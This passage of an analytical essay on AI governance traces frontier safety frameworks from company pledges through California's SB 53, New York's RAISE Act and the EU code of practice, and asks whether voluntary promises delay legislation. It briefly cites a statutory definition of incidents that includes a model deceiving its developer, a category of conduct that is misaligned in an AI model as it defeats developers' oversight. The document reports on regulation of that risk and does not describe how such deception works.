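The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute also took its criteria for frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, so the two groups' similar verdicts are not independent. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

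Still, the Seoul commitments seem to have had some effect. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, it had three to study. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline. Companies kept a promise to publish a document by a set date more reliably than a promise to hold back a valuable product in the future.

### From company policy to statute

Safety frameworks are also a good example of hardening, which in this case took three steps:

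1. **A few parties write a practice.** METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.
2. **Others copy it.** In Seoul, the signatories promised governments that they would each write one. Most of them had no framework at the time.
3. **A statute requires it.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

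California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025). The duty to comply makes the biggest difference. A company that ignored its framework before SB 53 risked bad publicity, but now the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

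| | Company frameworks, December 2025 | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | In 9 of 12 | Each company sets its own | Each company must explain how it defines and assesses its own |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Conditions for halting deployment in 9 of 12 | Promised | No general duty |
| Serious incidents | Practice varies | No deadline for reports | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
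| Penalty | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Legislators made some parts of the companies' voluntary commitments stricter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Google DeepMind says in its framework only that it "aims" to share information with governments in certain cases. California made reporting serious incidents a legal duty with a deadline, and protected employees who report dangers. New York shortened the usual deadline to 72 hours.

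But they left out the strongest promise, which was not to release a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. SB 53 forbids such a release only if the company's own framework does. The company can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause would therefore be lawful even if the pledge had been in a framework that the statute covered.

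SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises, because a company can now be fined for breaking them. Anthropic changed its pledge the month after the law took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change. The pledge's new conditions refer to competitors, which suggests commercial pressure, and the company has a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for its duties under California and EU law. Keeping a separate document might let companies make bolder promises outside the one they can be fined for breaking, but those promises would be as weak as they were before the law.

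### Who gained a say in California and New York

The Seoul text came from two host governments and the companies they approached. In California, elected legislators could amend the text in public, and anyone could write to them or attend a hearing. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, was one of the bill's official sponsors, which in California means an outside organisation that helps to develop a bill and argue for it. Campaign groups had no comparable role in Seoul. (Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, also sits on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, another reason to treat its grades with some caution.)

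The companies kept their influence. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published a draft report for comment before the legislature turned to SB 53. The new bill relied much more on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it.

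New York's law changed in a similar way. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

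In both states, opening the text to more people also gave companies another chance to weaken it. Companies are affected parties, so this is not in itself a failure of inclusion. But unlike large developers, few campaign groups can pay lobbyists in Sacramento and Albany at the same time.

The two statutes also affect many people who have no say in them. They apply to developers whose models are used around the world, but someone in Lagos or Lima has no representative in either legislature. Such users benefit if California's rules lead a developer to test its models better everywhere, but they cannot vote out the legislators if the rules overlook a danger that mainly affects them.

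### The EU's code of practice

The European Union worked in the opposite order. It first passed a binding law, the AI Act, and then used a voluntary code to fill in the details for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies can follow the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until European standards are ready.

The drafting was far more open than for any company pledge. The European Commission's AI Office began the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups, about 20 times as many as attended the Paris Call meeting. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, wrote the text and published three drafts for comment before the final version in July 2025.

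Access was still unequal. All participants could attend plenary sessions, join working groups and send written comments, though they had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. The companies that develop general-purpose models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which criticised the corporate majority on Europe's AI standards committee, complained that this gave large developers privileged access. The Commission's reason for the workshops was that these companies would have to apply the code. Developers can point out when a proposed test is impossible, but they can also call a test impossible when it is merely expensive, and people outside the workshops can't easily challenge them.

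It is hard to establish what the other participants achieved, but the chairs did make the companies' vague risk thresholds more precise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that company thresholds are rarely quantitative, whereas the code, as METR quotes it, requires risk tiers that "are measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code also allows signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is closer to the Seoul promise than California's SB 53 is. However, its publication requirements are weaker than those of SB 53. Signatories send their full framework to the AI Office, and need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

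Among the nine companies in the index, the choices were:

| Choice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies, and the Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden. Signing carries less legal weight than following an approved European standard, which brings a legal presumption of compliance. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same obligations under the AI Act, and it may have to answer more questions from the AI Office. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

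A company that refuses a purely voluntary pledge has no obligations under it, so the drafters have to offer terms it will accept. The drafters of the EU code had a stronger position, because a company that refused the code still had to comply with the law. This probably helps explain how they could consult a thousand people and still get several leading developers to sign.

### How much did the early authors lock in?

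Whoever writes the first version of a rule may settle its terms for everyone who comes later. The history of the frameworks partly supports this, but mainly for the form of the rules. In California, New York and the EU, developers write their own documents about how they manage severe risks. The two states require developers to publish them, while signatories of the EU code send theirs to the AI Office. Legislators could instead have set fixed limits on what a model may do, or required a licence before training, but they chose the form that METR and Anthropic had introduced two years before SB 53.

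Those who wrote the early commitments also influenced which dangers the rules cover. METR found that company frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The EU code requires signatories always to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's framework covers all four. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by large numbers of deaths or injuries or by damage above $1 billion. These rules mostly leave harms such as discrimination in lending, or a medical model that fails in a minority language, to other laws.

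That overlap doesn't prove that companies imposed their priorities, because many independent scientists also regard these as the gravest dangers. Some of those scientists chaired the working groups on the EU code. But someone who thinks discrimination belongs on the list now has to get a statute or code amended instead of contributing to a first draft.

China offers a rough comparison. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, require providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. The rules mainly control information and don't require companies to write frameworks for catastrophic risk. AI law therefore need not take the form that the American companies developed. But China's political system differs in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of company policies.

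The detailed terms have been much less stable. Incident deadlines, penalties and whistleblower protections came mostly from legislators. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies have also rewritten their own commitments. Anthropic's original pledge to pause has not become the industry standard, which suggests that companies that write early commitments cannot lock in their terms.

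Legislators who act early can also shape the rules that others adopt later. California and New York use the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes the theft of model weights if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. States that legislate later will find it convenient to reuse this definition, and developers will ask them to, because complying with one definition costs less than complying with several. The people who took part in California's legislative process in 2025 will then have had the most influence over the definition.

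### Do voluntary promises delay law?

Some critics think the main harm of voluntary promises is that they postpone legislation. Politicians have limited time, and a signing ceremony lets them say they have dealt with the problem. Companies can then argue that a law is unnecessary, or at least premature until the promises have had time to work.

American federal policy fits this account fairly well. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such a law. Instead, in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary text at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported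 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would therefore stick to self-regulation.

Supporters and critics can read the new accord differently. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, which suggests an alternative to law. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as leaving room for later federal legislation.

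However, the promises caused the delay only if Congress would otherwise have acted, and it has often failed to regulate technology without any such promises. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, not because companies had already made commitments. A pledge can also outlast binding policy. The next administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed some requirements on developers, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

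At state level, promises seem to have helped legislation pass. SB 53 became law 16 months after the Seoul summit. By then legislators could look at a dozen frameworks, and developers could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. Several people made a similar point to Transformer in 2024, describing the commitments as prototypes that let policymakers see how a rule might work. The drawback was that legislators mostly required what companies had already agreed to do.

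The threat of law also affects how well companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five companies with frameworks published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months before the six companies promised them at the White House. If the companies were promising what they already expected Illinois law to require, the state's legislators had more influence over that part of the accord than its list of signatories suggests.
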